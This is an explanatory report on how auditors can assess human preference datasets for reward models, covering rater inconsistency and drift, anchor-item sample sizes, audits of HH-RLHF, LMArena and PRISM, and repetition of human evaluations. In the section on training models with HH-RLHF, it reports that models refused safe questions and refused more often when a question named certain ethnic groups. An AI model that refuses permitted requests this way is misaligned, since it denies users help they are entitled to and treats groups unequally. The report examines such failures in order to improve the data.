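The dataset would show a 68% preference for A. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores would shrink from about 1.39 to 0.75, so the reward model would learn little more than half of the real difference in quality. An auditor who knows the flip rate can recover the original 80% preference by calculating (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.80.

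Extra raters also reduce the effect of random flips. On a question with a right answer, a single rater with a 20% flip rate is right 80% of the time, and the majority vote of five such raters is right about 94% of the time.

Agreement and self-consistency don't reveal systematic error shared by all raters. If an answer contains a confident mistake that every rater believes, they will all choose that answer, both now and next week. Both measures will be perfect, and adding raters will only make the wrong label look more certain.

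| Cause | Same rater, asked again | Different raters | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Sometimes changes, in either direction | Sometimes disagree | Add raters |
| Real disagreement | Gives the same answer | Disagree in a stable pattern | Record the split and ask for reasons |
| Unstable view | Changes with the wording, order or day | Disagree, mostly on certain items | Reword the item or reverse the order |
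| Shared error | Gives the same answer | Agree | Consult experts or known facts |

In practice the causes overlap, and raters slip more often on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 73.9% of their choices when they had first called an answer "much better", but 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A drop like this is plausible, but there were so few repeats that the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. The team then tested its reward models only on the clear preferences, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it would on ordinary data.

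Comparing agreement between raters with each rater's consistency over time can show how much disagreement comes from differences between people. For *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters scored some answers twice, knowingly or not.

Raters repeated their own scores 82% of the time, for a weighted kappa of 0.69, while the weighted kappa between different raters averaged 0.59. Agreement between raters was therefore 0.41 short of perfect, compared with 0.31 for raters' agreement with themselves. Very roughly, unsteady scoring accounted for three quarters of the shortfall between raters, and lasting differences between people accounted for the rest.

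Raters can pass easy attention checks and still score ordinary items inconsistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were. They gave identical answers the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments. But when they saw ordinary pairs a second time in reverse order, they repeated their score for overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases, although most changes were small.

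### Experts with different standards

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study are the best-documented case of real disagreement. They practised with the scoring rubric for 90 minutes before they began. Even so, the intraclass correlation, the study's main statistic, was 0.269 across all factors, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the chatbot's answers. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error.

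Two psychiatrists disagreed mostly in one direction, with one scoring higher than the other in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. If they had shared a standard and differed only through random error, the two percentages would have been about equal.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave reasons for their ratings. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks on the chatbot's limits only if it said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help. A rubric could list these two criteria separately, and the psychiatrists would then probably agree on whether an answer met each one. They might still disagree on whether a good answer needs to meet both. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further calibration would help, and warn that long group discussions could produce conformity instead of independent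 judgment.

Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so their self-consistency is unknown. The interviews took place after the scoring, and people can describe their past decisions as more orderly than they were. The fixed differences in strictness are too large to be slips, but some of the remaining variation may come from psychiatrists scoring inconsistently.

### Removing inconsistent raters

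Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should test whether raters' preferences are stable before training on them. They propose four tests: repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, and compare a rater's judgments on related items. They applied versions of these tests to PRISM and to a set of harm ratings called PluriHarms.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference. But PRISM raters often scored several models' replies together, so in some cases a rater may have scored an ordinary greeting lower because a better one appeared beside it. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent,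 so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

The rewording test used PluriHarms. On three pairs of prompts that the team considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the whole analysis included only seven pairs.

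The paper's appendix suggests that removing inconsistent raters flips about 11% of verdicts on harm, fewer than the published 18.6%. The team split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then drew panels of five from each. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the more consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) and the less consistent raters on 11. The published figure appears to combine the two, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

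The 13-point shift in average ratings needs similar care because it is the difference between the two halves. Dropping either half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. Verdicts from panels of five are also unstable, whoever is on them. If 60 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts about 43% of the time.

A more serious objection is that the filter may remove people with unusual but real views. It measures consistency without repeated items, dividing how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, by how much they vary across random sets of that rater's scores. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about self-harm a 90, while another gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The filter would count the second rater as less consistent, even though that rater may be the more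 thoughtful of the two.

The less consistent raters also tended to give lower harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65), so removing them makes the labels stricter. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), who collected the data, found in *PluriHarms* that harm ratings varied with people's backgrounds and values. For example, raters who had experienced more abuse online gave higher scores, and more educated raters gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation by themselves, but the pattern suggests that some lenient raters' scores reflect their actual views.

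Ghafouri and colleagues partly answer this concern. They found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so the filter doesn't obviously target a particular group. They did not establish whether filtering improves a reward model. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by removing raters only for contradicting themselves on identical items, and by publishing the results with and without those raters.

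### How examiners detect drift

Rater drift is a change over time in the standard that the same raters apply to the same kind of item. Practitioners sometimes use the term more broadly. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) describes "annotation drift" that occurs when team members leave or procedures change. An auditor should distinguish these cases from changes in raters' standards, because new staff and new instructions can change the labels even if no rater's standard has changed.

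Drift is easiest to see when the correct answers are known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a dataset in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 small pictures in a row. Their average accuracy on this easy task was 94.9%, but 18 people (under 1%) became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session. Of three raters with declining accuracy chosen for further study, two had passed the attention checks.

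Falling agreement is harder to explain when the items have no known answers. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The overall kappa of 0.76 still counted as excellent, so a reader who saw only that figure would have missed the decline.

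Two of the students gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests fatigue. But timing affected agreement most, with a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the delays to university deadlines. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together and talking, although the procedure called for independent work. In that case, the early figures were too high and the later ones were more accurate.

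Exam boards have long faced the same problem with essays, which many examiners mark over several weeks. They have three main ways to detect drift.

One way to detect drift in essay marking is to slip in anchor items, which are essays with an agreed mark. If an examiner matches the agreed mark 85% of the time in week one and 75% in week four, the examiner's marking has changed, since the essays are the same. In AI work these are usually called gold items. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a more expert team labelled 210 answers to check the regular raters' accuracy. To detect drift, however, the developer has to spread such items across the whole project and keep the results by date.

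Another method is to have raters re-label old work. Random mistakes should change labels in both directions, while drift should change most of them in the same direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this method on a small scale, with two people labelling examples of a rhetorical device in research papers. They kept 61 and 67 of their 80 repeated labels. The first person changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which shows no drift. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few to tell. The repeated labels alone could have missed a rise in the second person's share of "annoying" labels on one group of papers, from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day.

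The third method is a statistical model called the many-facet Rasch model. It estimates the strictness of each examiner together with the ability of each student and the difficulty of each task:

ln(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = ability − task difficulty − examiner severity − difficulty of step k

The analyst looks for drift by estimating each examiner's severity separately for each period. Suppose a student has a 70% chance of passing a pass-or-fail task. If the examiner's severity rises by 0.5 logits, the chance falls to about 59%. The analyst can distinguish examiner severity from student ability only if examiners mark some of the same work. If one examiner marks only school A and another marks only school B, the analyst can't determine whether lower marks at one school come from a stricter examiner or weaker students.

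### Why preference data are harder

The Rasch model suits scores for harm or quality, but it needs changes for preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a rater who becomes stricter with both answers makes the same choices as before. But the weight a rater gives to length, politeness or accuracy can drift. An analyst can add a term for each, such as the difference in length multiplied by the weight the rater gave to length that month.

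The larger difficulty is that other changes happening at the same time can look like rater drift. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week and gave the new versions to raters, who judged answers from three successive generations. Meta also collected preferences for Llama 2 in weekly batches while the model improved. Prompts change as raters learn what the model can do, and developers revise the instructions.

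Agreement can fall because the models get better, even if the raters don't change. Suppose the typical gap between two answers' scores is 1.5 at first. Raters then pick the better answer 82% of the time, and two raters agree on about 70% of pairs. Later, when both answers are good and the gap is 0.5, raters pick the better answer 62% of the time and agree on about 53% of pairs.

Anchor items help measure drift. The developer saves a set of old pairs with their exact text, gives each one a reference label from a large panel or experts, and mixes them into every round. The pairs should be moderately difficult, because raters will get obvious ones right even when tired. Raters may also recognise pairs they have seen before, or notice that the answers come from an older model, so the developer needs a supply of similar pairs to rotate. If new instructions change which answer should win, the reference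 label must change too, and the auditor should not compare accuracy before and after that date.

Researchers have published very little direct evidence on drift in preference datasets. The studies of pictures, tweets and research papers show that raters' standards can shift, but none of them involves choosing between chatbot answers. The 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cover three days, which is too short to reveal slow change. Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters rarely see the same answer twice in widely used preference datasets. HH-RLHF lacks even dates and rater identifiers. The public evidence can't establish whether drift is common or rare in commercial projects.

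### How many anchor judgments an audit needs

Detecting a modest change takes many judgments. Suppose raters match the reference labels 85% of the time in one period, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80% in the next, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of anchor judgments needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.80)²

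which is about 900. A fall to 75% is twice as large and needs only about 250 judgments per period.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent. If 30 raters judge 30 anchors each, one careless rater affects 30 judgments. A correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same rater would raise the required number of judgments from 900 to about 2,200. Using the same raters and the same pairs in both periods can offset some of this increase.

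Checks on individual raters are less precise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label project adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. Twenty repeats may be enough to identify someone who answers at random, but a rater with a true self-consistency of 80% could easily score from 65% to 95%.

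A fall in the team's accuracy may also come from a change in who is rating rather than from drift. Suppose 900 anchor judgments in January match the reference labels 85% of the time, and 900 in March match 80% of the time. The auditor then separates the March judgments by rater. Half came from people who were already working in January, and their accuracy went from 85% to 84%. The other half came from new recruits, who scored 76%. Most of the fall therefore comes from the new recruits, so the auditor should look at how the vendor recruited and trained them.

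## Examining a released dataset without its makers' help

Despite the gaps in HH-RLHF's records, anyone can download the full text of its conversations and see which reply the rater chose in each pair. Researchers have used text and labels like these to work out what raters favored and what a model learns from their choices.

### Reading the conversations in HH-RLHF

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) reported what they believe was the first outside audit of a preference dataset. They first found that about 73% of the pairs come from conversations in which raters asked for help, and the rest from conversations in which raters tried to provoke harm. The help conversations contain many cooking terms, such as "oregano", while the others contain more slurs and words about crime.

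Their counts of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, also show that raters tended to choose longer replies when they wanted help and shorter ones when they were judging harm. In the helpful part, chosen replies averaged 85 tokens and rejected ones 77. Subtracting this part from the totals for the whole dataset gives averages for the harmless part of about 39 tokens for chosen replies and 50 for rejected ones.

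A short reply can be a sensible refusal or an empty one, so someone has to read it. The team read 400 conversations from the harmless part to develop categories, then labelled about 4,200, a random 10% of those marked "chosen".

| Category | What the chosen reply did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstood, repeated the request or produced nonsense | 44.5% |
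| Harmful | Went along with the request or expressed a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

In one conversation, a user posing as a detective suggests framing a homeless man for murder. The chosen reply asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick instead. The rejected reply proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The label is arguably correct, because it records only that the chosen reply was less bad, not that it was good.

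With 4,200 conversations, sampling error is only about 1 percentage point. The team's own judgments are a larger source of uncertainty, since one person labelled each conversation. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, kappa was 0.50, which corresponds to the same label on roughly 70% of them. The number of acceptable replies barely changed, with 54 in one round and 60 in the other. The published counts for the second round add up to 413 rather than 400, so at least one is wrong. The finding that few replies were acceptable is therefore much more reliable than the label on any single conversation.

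The team also trained a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to label the remaining conversations. It produced similar shares but correctly identified only 52% of acceptable replies, so it adds little to the manual review. HH-RLHF shares this problem with BeaverTails, a later safety dataset in which raters had marked 45% of the preferred answers as harmful.

The prompts vary just as much. Clustering software sorted them into ten groups, including theft, racist language, privacy and one the team called "irrelevant". Some raters asked about violent crimes, while another asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The files don't mark how severe a prompt is, so training gives both kinds the same weight.

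### Training models on versions of the data

To find out whether these faults matter, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They made three versions of each model, one trained on the helpful part of the dataset, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first trained the models to imitate the chosen replies, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

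The test had 250 safe prompts that sound risky and 200 unsafe ones. The table shows how often each version refused.

| Model and type of prompt | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large, unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
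| OPT 2.7B, safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B, unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The harmless data did make the models safer. In a separate test with toxic prompts, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54–65% to 16–49%. But some apparent refusals were only statements that the model didn't understand the question. When asked how to terminate a contract, for example, Pythia trained on the full dataset apologised and said it didn't understand. The team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part.

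This is to be expected from the manual review, in which almost half of the chosen replies in the harmless part were failures to answer. The training method probably made it worse, because the first stage taught the models to copy those replies. Using the pairs only to fit a reward model would avoid direct copying, but the reward model might still learn to give confused replies high scores.

The models also treated demographic groups differently. The team inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe questions about nonsensical discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the data, while "young" and "old" were more common in the helpful part, so the models may have learned to associate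 some groups with harm. These rates come from one unusual type of question, so they don't measure how often the model would refuse an ordinary question that mentions African Americans.

The filtered dataset was meant to test this explanation. Removing prompts with identity terms cut the training data by 6,724 pairs, or about 4%, and lowered refusals of safe questions for almost every group. But GPT-2 also became 12 points less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Perhaps the models became less cautious in general because they were trained on fewer attempts to provoke harm. Removing 6,724 similar pairs without identity terms instead would help distinguish between the two explanations.

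### How 100 papers used HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 papers that cite the 2022 Anthropic paper behind the dataset, using Google Scholar's relevance ranking to choose them. Fewer than half were about safety. The team excluded four papers, mostly because they were inaccessible or barely mentioned the work. Its published list has 79 papers that only cite the work and 16 that use the data, eight for safety and eight as a benchmark for new training algorithms. A high citation count is therefore weak evidence that researchers have relied on the dataset itself.

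About half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a downside to making models safe. The trade-off is partly real, since a model can't both give and withhold instructions for a murder. But the team argues that researchers also use the trade-off to excuse failures caused by poor data, such as refusing a safe question because it names an ethnic group.

### Classifying values in Value Imprint

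Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, tried to measure which human values appear in training data. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for articles on human values and kept 120. From these they built seven categories:

- information seeking
- wisdom and knowledge
- duty and accountability
- civility and tolerance
- empathy and helpfulness
- well-being and peace
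- justice and human and animal rights

The distinction between the first two is subtle. A user who asks where to get a flu vaccination is seeking information for immediate use, while one who asks which branch of the military is largest is seeking knowledge.

Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand, after a trial on 200 examples in which their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.85. They then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to HH-RLHF and two other datasets: OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which has questions with pairs of answers, and Alpaca GPT-4, which has instructions with answers written by GPT-4.

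| Value | HH-RLHF, by hand | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice and rights | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The classifier was about 80% accurate, and people who checked 500 of its labels agreed with 84%. Its errors hardly affect the main result for HH-RLHF, because information and knowledge together make up about two thirds of the conversations whether the labels come from the classifier or from researchers. The errors matter far more for rare values. The classifier's share for justice was little more than half the share the researchers found by hand. In WebGPT, the 0.04% share for justice is about eight of 19,578 examples. If the classifier wrongly applied that label to one example in 1,000,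 it would produce about 20 false labels, more than twice the number reported.

The classifier was also weaker on some values than others. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for justice but only 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being. All these scores come from HH-RLHF, so accuracy could be lower on the other two datasets, which have a different style.

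An even larger problem is that readers can learn almost nothing about raters' preferences from the results, because the chosen and rejected conversations in HH-RLHF have nearly identical shares of each value in the table. This is partly inevitable, since the two conversations in a pair differ only in the last reply. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens, while the text before the last reply averages about 155 tokens by Chehbouni and colleagues' count. If the software cut long texts at the end, as is usual, the classifier often didn't process the last reply at all.

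Obi and colleagues classified only one of the two answers to each WebGPT question, and Alpaca GPT-4 has no human choices to examine. Value Imprint is therefore better evidence of what the conversations are about than of which values raters favoured. An auditor could use it to spot missing subjects, such as medical ethics in data for a medical chatbot.

### Finding the features that predict a choice

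In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) focused on the differences between the two answers in a pair. Their three-step method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what raters might like.

An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the software subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data into a few simpler parts, then reduces this difference to 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. If one feature represents emoji use, it is positive when answer A has more emojis, negative when B has more, and zero when they don't differ.

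The features start out as unnamed numbers, so in the second step a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. Another model tests the description on 300 new pairs. The team keeps the feature only if the second model's judgments match the feature's values better than chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

The third step uses the labels for the first time. For each feature, the team fits a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model, with something people can read in place of the hidden scores:

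P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × feature + c × difference in length))

The value of b shows how strongly the feature predicts the raters' choice. Including length prevents a feature such as "gives many details" from looking important only because raters like long answers.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing non-English conversations and questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics. The table has results from five of them and omits PKU-SafeRLHF and a mixture used to train the open model Tulu 3. Among those five, Community Alignment is a newer dataset that includes rater identifiers, and the Reddit data uses upvotes on comments.

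| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
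| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps | +17 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Many preferences conflict across datasets. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so the opposing preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

Preferences can also conflict within a dataset. Across HH-RLHF, raters disfavoured uncertainty and deflection, yet Chehbouni and colleagues found that almost half of the chosen replies in the harmless part failed to answer. The helpful part is nearly three times as large, so it dominates the average. An auditor should therefore analyse the two parts separately.

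The first two steps are useful even before anyone has labelled the data, because raters can't express a preference about something that never varies between answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as budget versus luxury travel.

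How much the features explain depends on the dataset. They achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF. Some of what they miss may depend on the prompt, which the method ignores.

### The votes against refusals on LMArena

Refusing was the strongest negative feature on LMArena. The gap of 31 points means that, after allowing for length, an answer won roughly 35% of the time when it refused more than its rival. Movva and colleagues found that, in the pairs where the feature was strongest, one model had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

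"Refusal" is only an approximate name for this feature. It appears in 16% of pairs, but an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. The weaker cases may include partial or evasive answers, which a voter could reasonably dislike. Voters also favoured sexual content even when neither model had refused, so annoyance at refusals can't explain everything.

The team then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest, making the refusal the preferred response. They trained a small reward model on the changed data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its other scores stayed within the margin of error.

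This is the source of the 37% safety gain in the paper's summary, which is measured in percentage points. The reward model trained on the original data scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the one trained on the corrected data was still wrong more than half the time. The re-labelling described in the summary involved no new raters. The team decided that the refusals should win and changed the labels accordingly. The test covered only a reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer a chatbot trained with it would be.

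Reversing the 1,000 labels also changed the leaderboard. When the team recalculated scores for 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Someone using the ranking to choose a model for a school or hospital might reasonably prefer the adjusted scores.

### Inferring written principles

In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with the judgments and looks for principles that would reproduce them.

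The team gives a language model each pair with its label, and the model generates principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the team discards principles that rarely apply or that predict the labels badly. The best few form the constitution. To test it, the team has a language model label pairs using only the constitution and counts how often those labels match the originals.

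This test works best when raters' preferences differ from the model's default choices. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human labels, GPT-4o already agreed with most raters, so a constitution didn't improve its predictions. When the team reversed all the labels, the method recovered some preferences that differed from GPT-4o's defaults, and the model's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 34% without a constitution to 61% with one inferred from half of the data.

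The team also used it to look for biases in about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. A principle favouring overly long answers matched about 57% of the relevant choices in LMArena and 58% in PRISM. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to fewer pairs but matched 72% of the relevant choices in PRISM.

Small samples can make a constitution look better than it is. In one experiment, the team inferred principles for two LMArena voters from nine and 12 votes, with no votes held back for testing. If software tries 400 independent principles that each have a 50% chance of matching any given vote, the probability that at least one matches all nine votes is about 54%. Auditors should therefore test principles on votes that were not used to choose them.

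Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features or principles from each method per dataset. Of the 50 from each method, 43 of theirs predicted raters' choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers but did as well as the newer method on PKU-SafeRLHF. It tends to find broad principles, such as answering the question directly, while the newer method finds narrower patterns. An auditor with a few hundred pairs could start with Inverse Constitutional AI and use the newer method on larger datasets.

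### Preferences without reasons

A feature can predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. Raters in Community Alignment strongly disfavoured answers that emphasised sustainability, but Movva and colleagues found that the subject was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since about 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down the subject everywhere, including in answers to questions about pollution. Findeis and colleagues make the same point about their principles, since several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well.

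Raters' written explanations can provide some evidence about why they chose one response over another. A language model compared 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment with the features active in each pair of responses. It found that 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

An auditor with only the text and labels also can't separate a rater's taste from the instructions. HH-RLHF raters were told to pick the more harmful reply, so a rater who enjoyed violent answers and one who hated them would have produced the same labels if both followed the instruction. LMArena voters had no such instruction, so the two datasets' opposite results on refusals may reflect different tasks as much as different people. To find out, an auditor would need the instructions and an experiment that varies them.

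All the datasets in these studies are public, and some are old. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and the LMArena votes compare models that developers have since replaced. Current commercial feedback may come from specialists who follow detailed rubrics and may reward quite different things. The code for *What's In My Human Feedback?* and *Inverse Constitutional AI* is public, so a developer could run it on private data and publish the features or principles it finds without releasing any conversations. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had analysed the right data, and they would need separate tests to find out whether a model had learned those preferences.

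## Repeating the labelling

A dataset shows what its raters chose, but only re-labelling it can show whether other people would choose the same. Language researchers have many times repeated human evaluations, in which people judge the output of a summariser, translator or chatbot. These raters do much the same work as people who label preference data, but their judgments are used to report a system's quality in a paper instead of to train a model.

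### How ReproHum chose its experiments

The ReproHum project aimed to have several laboratories repeat the same published evaluations, to learn which kinds give stable results. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that few evaluations were suitable for this.

The team searched papers from 2018 to 2022 at the field's main conference and in one of its journals. It excluded papers that only discussed evaluation, and those whose studies followed people over a long period, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for anyone to repeat the work, and about half did not give the number of raters. The team therefore wrote to every paper's authors.

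| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 |
| Suitable in kind and cost | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough to continue | 20 |
| All the necessary details known | 15 |

The 2023 report puts the share of papers suitable for repetition at 13%, which appears to be 15 of the 116. That would be about 8% of all 177 papers, though some of the excluded papers contained no human evaluation. When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had left a position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Some authors at companies refused for business reasons.

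The 15 papers contained 20 usable experiments, and the team picked six. Only one of the six was free of flaws. The faults included wrong figures in the published paper, a shuffling step that didn't work, and evaluators who did very different amounts of work although the paper reported equal shares. In one case the researchers barred people who failed an improvised attention check but kept the work those people had already done. In another they settled disagreements by using a favoured rater's answer instead of averaging.

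Anyone repeating an experiment with faults like these must either repeat the mistake or correct it and run a different experiment. These were the papers whose authors had kept their files and answered their email, so the papers that dropped out earlier are unlikely to have fewer faults.

ReproHum changed its plan. It would correct and standardise each experiment, have two laboratories run the new version independently, and compare their results with each other instead of relying on the original. Each laboratory fills in the Human Evaluation Datasheet before it starts and does not talk to the other. The project also stopped trying to recover every detail of the originals. Where something remained unclear, it agreed on a sensible solution for both laboratories to use, reasoning that a sound result should hold despite small differences.

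### A repetition that needed its authors' help

In *With a Little Help from the Authors*, Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023) report that they could not have finished repeating an experiment without help, even though it was unusually well documented. The original experiment, by Vamvas and Sennrich, tested a program that flags phrases where a machine translation may have left something out or added something. Two linguists each judged about 700 flagged phrases.

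Vamvas and Sennrich had published the data, guidelines and code from the original labelling. But their rating screen was a modified version of a free program called Doccano, and it didn't work with the updated Doccano. Installing the old version also failed, because some of the other software it relied on was no longer available. The labelling could be repeated only because Vamvas and Sennrich had kept a snapshot of the whole working system and shared it.

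Plátek and colleagues hired two German-speaking students for the English-to-German part of the experiment. The original linguists judged 2.3% of the phrases flagged as additions to be real additions, close to the students' 1.95%. For phrases flagged as omissions, the figures were 36.3% and 14.2%.

The raters recorded a reason for each judgment, and these reasons explain most of the gap. The linguists classed 107 phrases as real omissions of redundant information, but the students classed only seven that way. The students were much more likely to call such a translation correct and note that it had dropped a trivial detail. If only omissions of important information are counted, the two figures are 18.7% and 13.1%, and the gap shrinks from 22 points to 6. The two pairs of raters apparently noticed similar things but disagreed about whether a trivial omission is an error.

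Agreement within each pair did not reveal this difference. The students' kappa was 0.60 and the linguists' was 0.53, so a developer who had hired only the students would have seen slightly higher agreement and got a very different answer from one who had hired only the linguists.

The repetition also uncovered a bug in the original analysis script. When a sentence had several flagged phrases, the script kept only the last judgment and silently dropped the others. The loss was under 4% of the data and hardly affected the results, but anyone who had simply rerun the script would have reproduced the bug along with the published figures. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, lists among the known hazards that software bugs can persist even when results reproduce.

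### Scoring how close two results are

ReproHum scores closeness with the small-sample coefficient of variation, written CV*, which expresses the spread of repeated results as a percentage of their average. Belz (2021) sets it out in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of results, m is their average, and s* is their standard deviation, corrected because a small sample tends to understate the true spread. With two results, s* is the gap between them divided by 1.128.

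Suppose a chatbot's answers average 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and new raters give the same answers an average of 3.6. The scale has to start at zero, so the analyst first subtracts 1 from each figure, which leaves 3.0 and 2.6. Their average is 2.8, and s* is 0.4 / 1.128, or 0.354. Then

CV* = 100 × 1.125 × 0.354 / 2.8 = 14.2

Without the subtraction, the answer would be 10.5. The subtraction matters because a scale from 1 to 5 should give the same result as the same scale numbered 0 to 4. For two studies, the formula gives almost exactly the gap divided by the average.

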